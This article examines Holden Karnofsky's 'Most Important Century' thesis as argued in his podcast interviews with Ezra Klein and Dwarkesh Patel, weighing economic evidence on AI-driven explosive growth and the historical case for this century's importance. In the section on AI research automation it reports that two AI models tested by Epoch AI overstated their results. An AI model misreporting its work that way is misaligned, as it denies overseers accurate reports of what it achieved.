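# Holden Karnofsky's podcast interviews with Ezra Klein and Dwarkesh Patel on the "Most Important Century"

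## The blog series, the interviews and their audiences

The "Most Important Century" is a series of posts that Holden Karnofsky, an American grantmaker, wrote in 2021 for his personal blog, Cold Takes. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, an organisation that advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. He argues in the series that this century will probably bring artificial intelligence (AI) that can do the work humans do to advance science and technology, and that its arrival could determine humanity's long-run future. He also made the argument in two long podcast interviews, one with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, released on 5 October 2021, and one with Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer then early in his career, released on 3 January 2023. He returned to the subject in August 2025 on another podcast, Clearer Thinking.

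### From bed nets to AI

Karnofsky came to AI through charity. He says in The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021) that around 2006, a few years out of college, he wanted a website that recommended where a donation would help the most people. He could not find one, so he and a co-worker, Elie Hassenfeld, started GiveWell. It looks for charities that have strong evidence behind them, are cost-effective, and can use more money. An early good fit was the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets costing about $5 each. In 2021, GiveWell estimated that charities of this kind save a life for every $3,000 to $5,000.

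Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell after its founders met Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who wanted to give away their fortune. Advising one very rich family opened up options that did not suit a public website, including what Karnofsky calls hits-based giving, in which an occasional enormous success makes up for many disappointing grants. His job became finding important ideas that other people were ignoring. This led him to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, where he encountered the idea of a most important century. "It's not my idea at all," he told Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*.

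Karnofsky was slow to accept the idea. Patel read him some of his remarks from 2014, when he was arguing with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group under Eliezer Yudkowsky that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had said that he could see a path to doing good in Africa but saw no such path for the far future. He told Patel that more than half of the reason he changed his mind was that he had kept thinking about the question and had learned what research people could do to reduce the risk. Most of the rest was progress in AI. Since about 2014, fundamentally simple systems running on a great deal of computation had improved at many unrelated tasks. He no longer thought it wild that the same methods might lead to the kind of AI whose dangers the institute studied.

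Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, which builds such systems, including the Claude models. The biography in Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025) lists him as a member of technical staff who helps to design the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, he led the development of the version released in February 2026. Open Philanthropy has become Coefficient Giving, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, well before he joined. He mentioned her to Klein as the author of a planned book on technology and gender equality, and told Patel that she and his brother-in-law had worked on the language model GPT-3, but Anthropic did not come up in either conversation.

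### The thesis in outline

When Klein asked what made this century so important, Karnofsky answered with three points and a "bonus point four".

Karnofsky began with the claim that the long-run future could be radically unfamiliar, whether as a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. His usual example is digital people, hypothetical conscious minds that run as software. They need not have health problems or a limited lifespan, and whoever ran their virtual environment could decide everything that happened to them there. He told Klein that this was an example of how strange things could get, not a forecast.

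Karnofsky next claims that the right kind of AI could turn that distant future into a near one. Writers on the subject use the term "transformative AI" for systems that change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the interviews, Karnofsky uses it more concretely to mean AI that can do all the key things humans do to advance science and technology. If computers could supply new ideas, and more resources could buy more computers, economic growth might become explosive, with the growth rate itself continuing to rise. He suggested to Patel that people might see thousands of years' worth of change in a much shorter time.

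The remaining step in the argument is that AI of this kind will be developed before the century ends. Karnofsky put the chance of that at "more than 50-50" on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

These steps do not fully establish the conclusion, because a century could bring enormous change and still matter little to later ones if later generations could undo it. Karnofsky therefore needs a further premise, that a civilisation near the limits of technology might be extremely stable, since rulers might not age and few new inventions would upset the order of things. He gave this premise to Klein partway through their conversation and to Patel at the start. Karnofsky calls this lock-in, a state in which a society's values or rulers stay fixed for a very long time. If lock-in is possible, the starting conditions matter a great deal, and the people alive during the transition have what he described to Patel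 as the last chance to shape it. His leading fear is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as intended.

Another objection to an argument about the far future is that nobody can predict it. This has some force against longtermism, the view that effects on future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now, and Karnofsky conceded to Klein that almost any idea about what will matter in a billion years is probably wrong. But if the thesis is true, one would have to foresee only the events of the next few decades that have lasting consequences, which is still hard but in a more ordinary way.

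The bonus point is that our era already looks very odd, for reasons unrelated to AI. Life on Earth is more than three billion years old and stone tools are a few million, yet on almost any measure of growth or invention, most of what has happened came in the last few hundred years. Patel asked whether this strangeness was a reason to expect transformative AI, and Karnofsky said it was not. The central claim is about AI, and the historical material answers the objection that the whole story sounds too crazy to believe, which had been Karnofsky's own main objection in 2014. A reader who accepts the historical argument therefore has one less reason to dismiss the thesis, but still needs separate grounds for expecting transformative AI.

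### The conversations

Klein's 90-minute episode was titled "How to Do the Most Good", and roughly the first half is about charity. Klein, who had given through GiveWell for years, asked about bed nets, how to weigh a chicken's welfare against a human's, and the history of philanthropy, where Karnofsky's favourite successes include the crop research behind the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill. The conversation then moved to longtermism and from there to AI. Klein had warned listeners in the introduction that the episode "will go to some very strange places" and was not the show's normal fare. He added that he did not know whether the wilder predictions were right and had "a lot of trouble believing" them, though he thought it good to consider a wider range of predictions.

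Patel's conversation is longer than Klein's and starts with the subject that Klein's reached only halfway through. *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), the episode's entry on the podcast app Metacast, lists its original title, "Transformative AI & Most Important Century", and its length, 1 hour 56 minutes. Patel's show was then called the Lunar Society. Judging by the chapter marks, about 80 of the 116 minutes cover the thesis and predicting the future. Much of the rest covers Karnofsky's other writing, on ethics and careers, with a few minutes on a grant to OpenAI. Patel had read widely in the blog and spent most of the time trying out objections.

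The conversation was probably recorded some months before its release. Karnofsky names Sam Bankman-Fried beside Moskovitz and Tuna as a billionaire interested in doing as much good as possible, and gives no sign that anything had gone wrong. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. To show how fast AI was moving, Karnofsky cites GPT-3 and Minerva, a Google model that solved mathematics problems. Neither man mentions ChatGPT, which would have been hard to leave out after OpenAI released it at the end of that November. Patel also describes *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill, as new. It was published in August 2022. This evidence suggests that they recorded the interview in the late summer or autumn of 2022, so people who played it in January 2023 were probably hearing a view of AI from before the public had used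 a capable chatbot.

Spencer Greenberg interviewed Karnofsky, who was by then at Anthropic, for an episode of Clearer Thinking dated 28 August 2025. The official list of questions for the episode includes many topics from the earlier interviews, such as whether the growth of the last century can continue and whether researchers have already made the easiest scientific discoveries. It also includes whether a swarm of AI systems could speed up research and whether human control can keep pace with the systems' power. According to an unofficial summary with the same title, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), Karnofsky guessed that 6 to 12 months would separate AI that matches the best human research teams from superintelligence. The summary is a second-hand paraphrase, so it is weak evidence for exactly what he said. If it is accurate, he had by 2025 estimated the length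 of the "explosion", which he had left vague in the earlier interviews.

### What the blog was for

Near the end of the interview, Patel asked why the head of a large organisation would want a second job as a blogger. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy was making high-stakes funding decisions based on very unconventional views, and he thought there was something wrong with a big foundation quietly believing enormously important things that nobody else believed. Publishing the views would help people seeking grants understand the funder's thinking. Some of them might come to agree, which would lead to more good work to fund. He also knew of no better way to find any mistakes than to publish the argument and hope it drew attention. He kept the blog off Open Philanthropy's own site so that he could write as he liked.

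Karnofsky had told Klein much the same thing about a year earlier, adding that writing helped him clarify his thinking. In *Beta Readers are Great*, he describes recruiting volunteers to read his drafts, because one of his goals was to explain his "weirdest views clearly" and ordinary readers who dislike a post click away without saying why.

These aims conflict somewhat. A funder who publishes his reasoning learns something from critics, but he also shows applicants what he would like to hear, and some people will agree with him because they want funding. Agreement from people who hoped for a grant therefore deserves less weight than agreement from people who had nothing to gain. Karnofsky did not discuss this problem with Patel.

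Patel asked whether feedback had changed Karnofsky's mind on any important view. Karnofsky mentioned a post by the writer Dan Luu on the track record of futurists. It contained data new to him, but he had not yet read it properly. He said that public criticism had supplied much of the material for his own posts on the weakest points of the series, and that he now paid more attention to those points. When Patel observed that none of this sounded like a large change of mind, Karnofsky agreed. He said that dropping the thesis "would be a big, a big change" and that no critique had been deep or strong enough to make him do so. He had also heard from people who thought he was underselling the thesis and should be planning for transformative AI much sooner.

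By Karnofsky's own account, criticism had changed which parts of the argument he defended, but not his conclusion. This could be a sign that the argument is sturdy, but one would also expect it of a thesis as loose as "this could be the most important century", which very few discoveries made within a year or two could contradict.

### Exposure and influence

There is little evidence of how many people heard the series' argument only because of the interviews. The evidence on whether hearing it changed what anyone thought or did is limited to a few remarks.

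Klein's show was backed by a national newspaper and its audience had no particular interest in AI, so his episode very likely reached more newcomers than Patel's. There seems to be no public download figure for the episode, and its format probably lost it some listeners. The introduction mentioned Karnofsky's belief that this might be the most important century, but he explained why only after about 45 minutes on charity. Klein promised a link to Cold Takes in the show notes, but there is no public record of how many people followed it. Karnofsky may have had better information, since he asked his readers in *Cold Takes reader survey* to fill in a form that included some basic questions about who they were. The announcement contains no results or subscriber count.

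A third-party page for the YouTube video of Patel's episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), shows 7,600 views. The count is undated and leaves out people who listened through a podcast app, who may be most of the audience for a two-hour conversation. Patel also announced the episode on an online forum for effective altruists, where it drew two comments. A reader wondered how much of it would already be familiar, and Patel replied that, if anything, newcomers might be frustrated by how little context he had given them. His natural audience was therefore people who knew the subject, and for many of them the interview would have been a second or third encounter with the thesis.

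Those people had other ways of finding it. According to an index to Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a large following among effective altruists, Karnofsky first appeared there in July 2021, when its readers learned that he had started Cold Takes, more than two months before Klein's episode. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also interviewed him about the series in 2021. Someone who took up AI safety in 2023 and remembered the phrase "most important century" could have picked it up from any of these, or from a friend. A survey of how people entered the field could show the interviews' influence only if it asked about particular episodes. No such survey has come to light, nor has any later press report that traces a decision to one of the interviews.

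The remaining evidence comes from the hosts, who heard the full interviews. Klein was still doubtful after his conversation with Karnofsky. He expresses that doubt in his introduction, which he evidently recorded afterward, since it refers to the predictions "we discuss at the end". The interview may have kept him reading Karnofsky's work. In November 2021 he tweeted about a Cold Takes post on different ideas of how to make the world better, and Karnofsky replies to those tweets in *Cold Links*. The tweets are good evidence of Klein's continued interest, but not of his agreement.

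Patel moved further towards Karnofsky's view. At the end of their conversation Karnofsky asked what he thought of the thesis. Patel said that he had been questioning small points but did not disagree with the main claim, and that preparing for the interview and trying to come up with objections had left him "a little bit more convinced". This is the only documented case of influence connected with either interview, and the influence was modest. Patel was speaking directly to his guest, when politeness favours agreement, and he credited his preparation, which was chiefly reading, rather than anything Karnofsky had said that day. Still, his agreement carries more weight than that of someone who had never looked for objections. He had begun to wonder whether he could do something about the issue early in his career, but when Karnofsky asked if he had any ideas, he said no. Asked whether he had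 considered alignment research, he said that he had thought about it a little, and that in two or three months he would think really hard about what he wanted to do.

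## The claim that AI could cause explosive growth

Karnofsky's claim that AI could make the distant future arrive soon depends on a theory of economic growth. He described it to both hosts as a loop in which people have ideas, ideas produce more resources, and more resources support more people, who have more ideas. He said the loop broke about two hundred years ago, and that AI that could have ideas of its own would restart it.

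### The growth feedback loop

To see why such a loop makes growth accelerate, suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful in a given year, and each invention raises total output by the same percentage because anyone can copy it. Doubling the population then doubles the number of inventions, and output grows twice as fast. If the extra output goes into feeding more children, the population rises along with output and the growth rate keeps climbing. Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that this described periods of history when productivity gains supported a larger population but hardly made people richer.

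An example shows how much the difference matters. Two economies start at size 1 and initially grow by 2% a year. One keeps growing at that rate, while the other's growth rate doubles each time its size doubles.

| Years from the start | Size at a constant 2% | Size with accelerating growth | Growth rate of the accelerating economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 8% |
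| 43.75 | 2.4 | 8 | 16% |
| 46.9 | 2.6 | 16 | 32% |

After 25 years the accelerating economy is only about a fifth larger than the steady one. But each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and in the equation used for the table, dY/dt = 0.02Y², the size Y becomes infinite in year 50. No real economy could become infinite, so something would have to interrupt the acceleration before then. Karnofsky told Patel that the simplest projection of economic history has the same shape and reaches an infinite growth rate this century.

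Karnofsky does not expect that by default, because of the demographic transition. When people became richer, they stopped having more children, and, as Klein pointed out, they now have fewer. More resources therefore no longer produce more people to have ideas, and this breaks the feedback loop.

Karnofsky took this account from economists. He told Klein that the loop was very common in the growth models surveyed in an Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, and he mentioned a paper by the economist Chad Jones. The report seems to be Tom Davidson's and the paper is probably *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, both of which are on the reading list for Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. Jones uses semi-endogenous growth models, in which ideas get harder to find, so lasting growth needs ever more people looking for them. As Karnofsky summarised the paper,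 growth over the last hundred years came instead from more education and a better allocation of resources, neither of which can improve indefinitely.

AI would supply the missing researchers, because more resources would buy more computers to run it. Karnofsky told Klein that the AI would only have to be as good as humans at advancing science, not better.

### Klein's objections

Klein first responded that growth did not seem to be accelerating. He said it had been fairly steady at about 2% for some time, and people were more used to hearing about stagnation. Karnofsky agreed, and said he thought stagnation was the likely default without a substitute for the missing people. His claim is conditional on a kind of AI that did not exist in 2021, so steady growth then was no evidence against it, and it is hard to test before such AI arrives.

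Klein then objected that growth uses up finite resources such as fossil fuels, and that it had already endangered the climate and driven other species to extinction. Karnofsky replied that humans have needs that are very hard to supply, including a habitable planet, whereas running more AI takes only more computers. He said the metal, electricity and cooling that computers need are all abundant in space. His reply explains how a population of AI systems could keep growing where a human one could not, but it does little to address Klein's worry about damage on Earth. Karnofsky himself said later in the interview that nobody can turn a bunch of metal into a friendly climate.

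Klein also asked about work that stays slow however good the ideas are. Companies have to test new drugs on people, for example, and builders need wood for houses. Karnofsky conceded that trials might always hold medicine back, but thought that enough artificial minds could propose a very large number of drugs at once, and people might then wait a few years for the results. But trials also need patients and doctors, so having more drugs to test would mean longer waits for trials unless AI also became better at picking the ones that work. Karnofsky mentioned cheap solar energy as another likely benefit and did not address the example of houses.

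Karnofsky also argued more generally that an AI economy would be enormously important even if it could do nothing for humans. If AI systems multiplied and spread through space but people couldn't use that wealth to improve human lives, he said, it would be "really bad news", not a reason to lose interest. This is a fair defence of the thesis as a whole, but it concedes part of the claim about growth. Klein was asking about growth in the usual sense, the value of what an economy makes and people consume. Karnofsky had moved on to "general potency", or the ability to make things happen, which could increase greatly while measured growth stayed ordinary.

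### The step that resists automation

Patel generalized Klein's worry about slow steps. Even if AI took over nearly every part of invention, one part that still needed a human, or an experiment that couldn't be sped up, could be a bottleneck that slows the rest. Karnofsky called this "the single best criticism" of the thesis and his own biggest point of skepticism.

He replied that explosive growth does not require automating the whole economy. Automating AI development and the production of the chips and energy it needs might be enough. AI systems could design better algorithms and chips, robots could do most of the manufacturing, and the new chips would run AI systems that were better at design. A huge population of artificial researchers could also look for ways around any remaining obstacles, for example by simulating many of the experiments they would otherwise have to run.

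The reply's reliance on robots is a weak point. Moments later, Karnofsky told Patel that AI was making much less progress in robotics than in software, and suggested that taking the cap off a water bottle might be among the hardest tasks to automate. The two remarks do not contradict each other, because a chip factory is more orderly than a kitchen, but the loop he described still requires machines to do a great deal of physical work.

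Davidson and Jones, whose work Karnofsky had mentioned to Klein, have since come to emphasise different things. Jones stresses "weak links", the tasks that limit output because everything else depends on them. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers do some things very fast, but people still have to decide what to compute and which hypothesis to test.

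Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and the formula holds when σ is below 1. Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would add only about 2% if σ is 0.5. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would add 18% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, and 50% if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple.

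These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, so they leave out the feedback loop in which automation speeds up the search for ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy with that loop. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The historical data behind these projections are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Using the resulting automation rate, they estimate that machines across private business improve at least 3.6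 percentage points a year faster than people. Halving that rate cuts the minimum to 0.1 points.

The simulation also does not quite test Karnofsky's reply, because it automates the production of goods and ideas together, whereas he expected a few crucial industries to advance much faster than the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its model, progress in one area of research raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

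The disagreement is thus largely about speed, since Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion when they assume that automation is rapid everywhere and that there is no task people must always do. There is little evidence to settle it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, take the possibility very seriously but say they lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks will matter.

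Physical production may also matter more than Karnofsky's emphasis on science suggests. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a rough, subjective estimate of about 50% for the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress. Its estimate is about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips, which is the part of the loop that needs factories.

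### Computing power as a bottleneck

Software can still advance first, because developers can use a better program almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build. The obvious bottleneck for software research is the computing power needed for experiments. Karnofsky's hope that many artificial researchers would find ways around obstacles depends, in this case, on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

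Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on staff, wages and computing at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they treated researchers and raw computing power as the two inputs to research, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers can readily replace computing power and an explosion is possible. When they instead assumed that the second input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That would make extra researchers almost useless without extra experiments. The possibility of an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can substitute for computing power, which the study cannot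 settle. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

Some newer evidence suggests that good judgement lets researchers get more from scarce computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The benefit of having the same model think for longer is less certain. An elaborate set-up that made the earlier Opus 5.0 reason for longer had an estimated 1.38 times the efficiency of the model's ordinary maximum setting, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

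In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI could replace human researchers quickly enough for progress to become self-reinforcing without new hardware. AI would have to take over more research tasks and do more work with each unit of computing power. Tadepalli estimates that the rate of return on research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, is 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Runaway progress occurs in 49% of the simulations. These leave out experiments, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could only lower that figure.

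### Scientists before teachers

Patel doubted that AI and energy would be easy to automate, since they are among the fields humanity has advanced most recently. Karnofsky answered that the hardest jobs to automate may be hard for reasons unrelated to intelligence. People might not trust a machine in a business deal or want one to care for them when they are sick. Regulations protect doctors and teachers, and parents may insist on a human teacher. Scientists can work on new theories in a laboratory without much interference, so AI might take their jobs before a teacher's or a doctor's. He could even imagine "really wacky stuff" arriving before self-driving cars because of how regulations work.

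Mathematics has gone much as he suggested. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because proofs don't require licences, patients or laboratories. Solving open problems is also only part of a mathematician's job.

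Medicine has proved more open to AI than Karnofsky's remark implies. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), an AI system in Utah can now prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Regulation has still slowed the change, since the system can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, and a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients.

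Schools offer better support. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) that New York City has banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students and that Los Angeles has announced a moratorium for all students. Neither district was deciding whether to replace teachers, but the bans show that public institutions can keep a capable technology out of classrooms.

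Self-driving cars came into use without waiting for stranger technology. Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Regulation still had the kind of effect Karnofsky described, as when California barred the cars from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure. He offered the comparison as something he could imagine rather than a forecast, so the cars' arrival counts only mildly against him.

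His point about the bottle cap concerns ordinary physical skill, and it still fits what economists expect. Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, and negotiating a delicate business deal. Karnofsky gave Patel a similar list.

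### Faster research and faster growth

In 2021 Karnofsky told Klein that AI systems could play chess and transcribe audio but were "not advancing science and technology on their own". That is no longer true, at least in mathematics. The feedback loop depends more directly on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and the evidence on that is mixed.

AI systems are doing more of the work of AI research and development. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's figures that AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development by itself in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people giving only broad direction. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found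 that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that success rate, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

More work by AI has not clearly meant faster progress. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Something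 may have changed in between, but the measured trend is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the harder part of research, coming up with a good new idea. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Karnofsky's loop needs AI that can produce such ideas, which these models could not yet do reliably. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

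Even if AI research took off, economic growth might not follow quickly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems far better than humans at everything might still not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and new products have to comply with regulations. Klein raised these delays in 2021 with his examples of drug trials and houses.

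## The claim that it could happen this century

AI that restarted the growth feedback loop would make this century important only if it arrived before 2100. Karnofsky thinks it probably will, based on forecasts of AI. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he points to the strangeness of our era only to answer the reaction that the conclusion is too wild to be true.

Karnofsky described a hypothetical listener who sees how fast AI is improving and imagines it doing all the key work of science within decades. Only one known species can do that work, and AI would be like a second one that people could copy at will. The listener rules this out as too crazy. Karnofsky then brings in the history to show that this century is not a random pick from millions of ordinary ones.

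### Growth over 10,000 years

His main historical evidence is economic growth. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky adapts a calculation he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. If the economy grew by 2% a year, his estimate for the richest countries, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The Milky Way has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He gave Patel a rounder figure of 10,000 years. By then the economy would have grown by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, which is more than 10¹⁶ of today's world economies per atom.

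Patel asked why growth couldn't simply slow to 0.5%. He thought it would then take about 25,000 years to reach the limit. The next galaxy is about 25,000 light-years away, he said, so people could expand into new territory as the old ran out. Karnofsky was right to doubt this, though he had no figures to hand.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow 10⁷⁰-fold | Time to grow 10⁸⁰-fold | Time to grow 10⁸⁶-fold |
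|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 8,100 years | 9,300 years | 10,000 years |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 32,300 years | 36,900 years | 39,700 years |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 161,300 years | 184,300 years | 198,100 years |

At 0.5% a year, 25,000 years of growth multiplies the economy by only about 10⁵⁴, so Patel's date is too early. The distance he gives matches that of the Canis Major Dwarf, a clump of stars that some astronomers count as a small galaxy. But it is slightly nearer to us than the centre of the Milky Way and would add very little matter. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. After 32,300 years, travellers moving at the speed of light would not have crossed the Milky Way.

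Reaching more distant galaxies would not sustain growth for long. Within t years, light can reach a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³, and that volume grows at a yearly rate of 3/t. The rate drops below 2% after 150 years and below 0.5% after 600, so from then on even an economy growing at 0.5% grows faster than the reachable volume. Between years 32,300 and 64,600, the reachable volume increases eightfold, while the economy grows by another factor of 10⁷⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and instant access to all of them would allow less than 5,000 extra years of growth at 0.5%.

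A better objection is that economic value does not consist of atoms. A good novel needs no more paper than a bad one, and a galaxy's atoms can form vastly more arrangements than there are atoms. Karnofsky accepts that growth might continue this way, but in a follow-up on Cold Takes he calculates what that would require. After about 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, there would have to be as many people as atoms in the galaxy, each having a year some 20 billion times better than a perfect year. This makes endless growth hard to believe, though the argument relies on a judgement about how good a life can be. Energy is a firmer measure. Karnofsky cites an estimate that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. At 0.5% a year, the same increase would take about 11,400 years.

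Karnofsky's second reply to Patel doesn't depend on a physical limit to growth. If growth fell to 0.5% and stayed there, the couple of centuries at 2% would still be the fastest-changing period in history, and a fall to 0.01% would make them even more unusual. He is right, but the reply also shows how little the growth argument can predict, since someone could accept every number in the table and still expect no explosion. In the post, he lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possible futures, and a slow decline to 0.5% is a mild form of stagnation.

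### From one of 80 centuries to number one

If growth at today's rate can last at most another 82 centuries, this is one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Karnofsky argued to Patel that this makes it much less outlandish to claim that ours is the most important century. Once uncontroversial reasoning has put it in the top 80, he said, the chance that it ranks first starts above 1%, and raising that to 10%, 20% or 30% does not require a massive update.

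The arithmetic supports him. Moving from 1 in 80 to 10% requires evidence that is about 9 times as likely if this is the most important century as if it is not. Reaching 30% requires evidence about 34 times as likely. Starting from one in a million, reaching even 10% would require evidence about 110,000 times as likely.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "fastest-growing" to "most significant". Starting from a chance of 1 in 80 means assuming that the most important century is one of the fast-growing ones, and that each of these is equally likely to be it. But a century of slow growth could matter more, for example if a war or an engineered disease ended civilisation. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the most important century is a fast-growing one should start from 1 in 160. Patel came close to this point when he asked whether the century of the Industrial Revolution,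 which he credited with 8% growth, might be more important than this one. The economy has not grown nearly that fast over any century, but Karnofsky agreed that by growth alone the last century or two look more special than this one.

Karnofsky thinks growth is only one way the present stands out. Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery begins in 4 million BC, yet 553 of its 654 pages cover the years since 1500. Karnofsky allows that such books may favour the recent past. He also points out that we see no other life in the galaxy and believe our descendants could fill it, which would put us among the earliest life there. This applies equally to people who think space settlement is 100,000 years away. He told Patel that their view and his would look the same "down to the pixel" on a timeline of the galaxy.

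Patel was still not convinced that any of this had implications for AI, and found it odd that a model of when a technology will arrive should include the rate of economic growth. Karnofsky answered that if growth was already accelerating around the year 0 and has mostly kept accelerating since, there may be a general pattern, and one might expect more acceleration. This answer is weaker than his original one, because he himself says the feedback loop behind the pattern broke two centuries ago.

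Patel also asked what would remain of the argument if someone proved that current AI methods could not scale. Karnofsky said he would still want the world to look for the next big thing. Three hundred years ago, he said, people who wanted to do good thought about poverty or spreading their religion, and worrying about the steam engine would have seemed crazy.

### Earlier prophets

Patel said that people have often been convinced they were living in an especially important time, so perhaps we should give very little credence to anyone who thinks so. Karnofsky doubted that the belief was so common, since he had not often seen it in older political philosophy. But he granted that people like to feel important, that most who reach this conclusion will be wrong, and that he might be one of them. He argued that if everyone who reached this conclusion dismissed it, the few who do live at a crucial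 time would do the wrong thing. He would rather they all took it reasonably seriously and acted on it without lying or breaking the law.

This is good advice about how to act, but it does not make the belief more likely to be true. Karnofsky needs evidence for the belief that would also persuade someone with no wish to be important.

Patel's other historical objection was that people who forecast disaster tend to be too pessimistic. In the 1970s, many expected oil or food to run out because they could not foresee the technology that would prevent it. Karnofsky agreed, and said this was part of the reason he did not think AI was almost certain to wipe out humanity. But he thought the mistake had been avoidable, because someone could have noticed that the population had long been growing and that people kept finding new resources. He thought some had said so. Patel's examples are relevant to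 whether AI will turn out badly, not to when it will arrive. If anything, they favour an early arrival, because the people who predicted famine underestimated technology.

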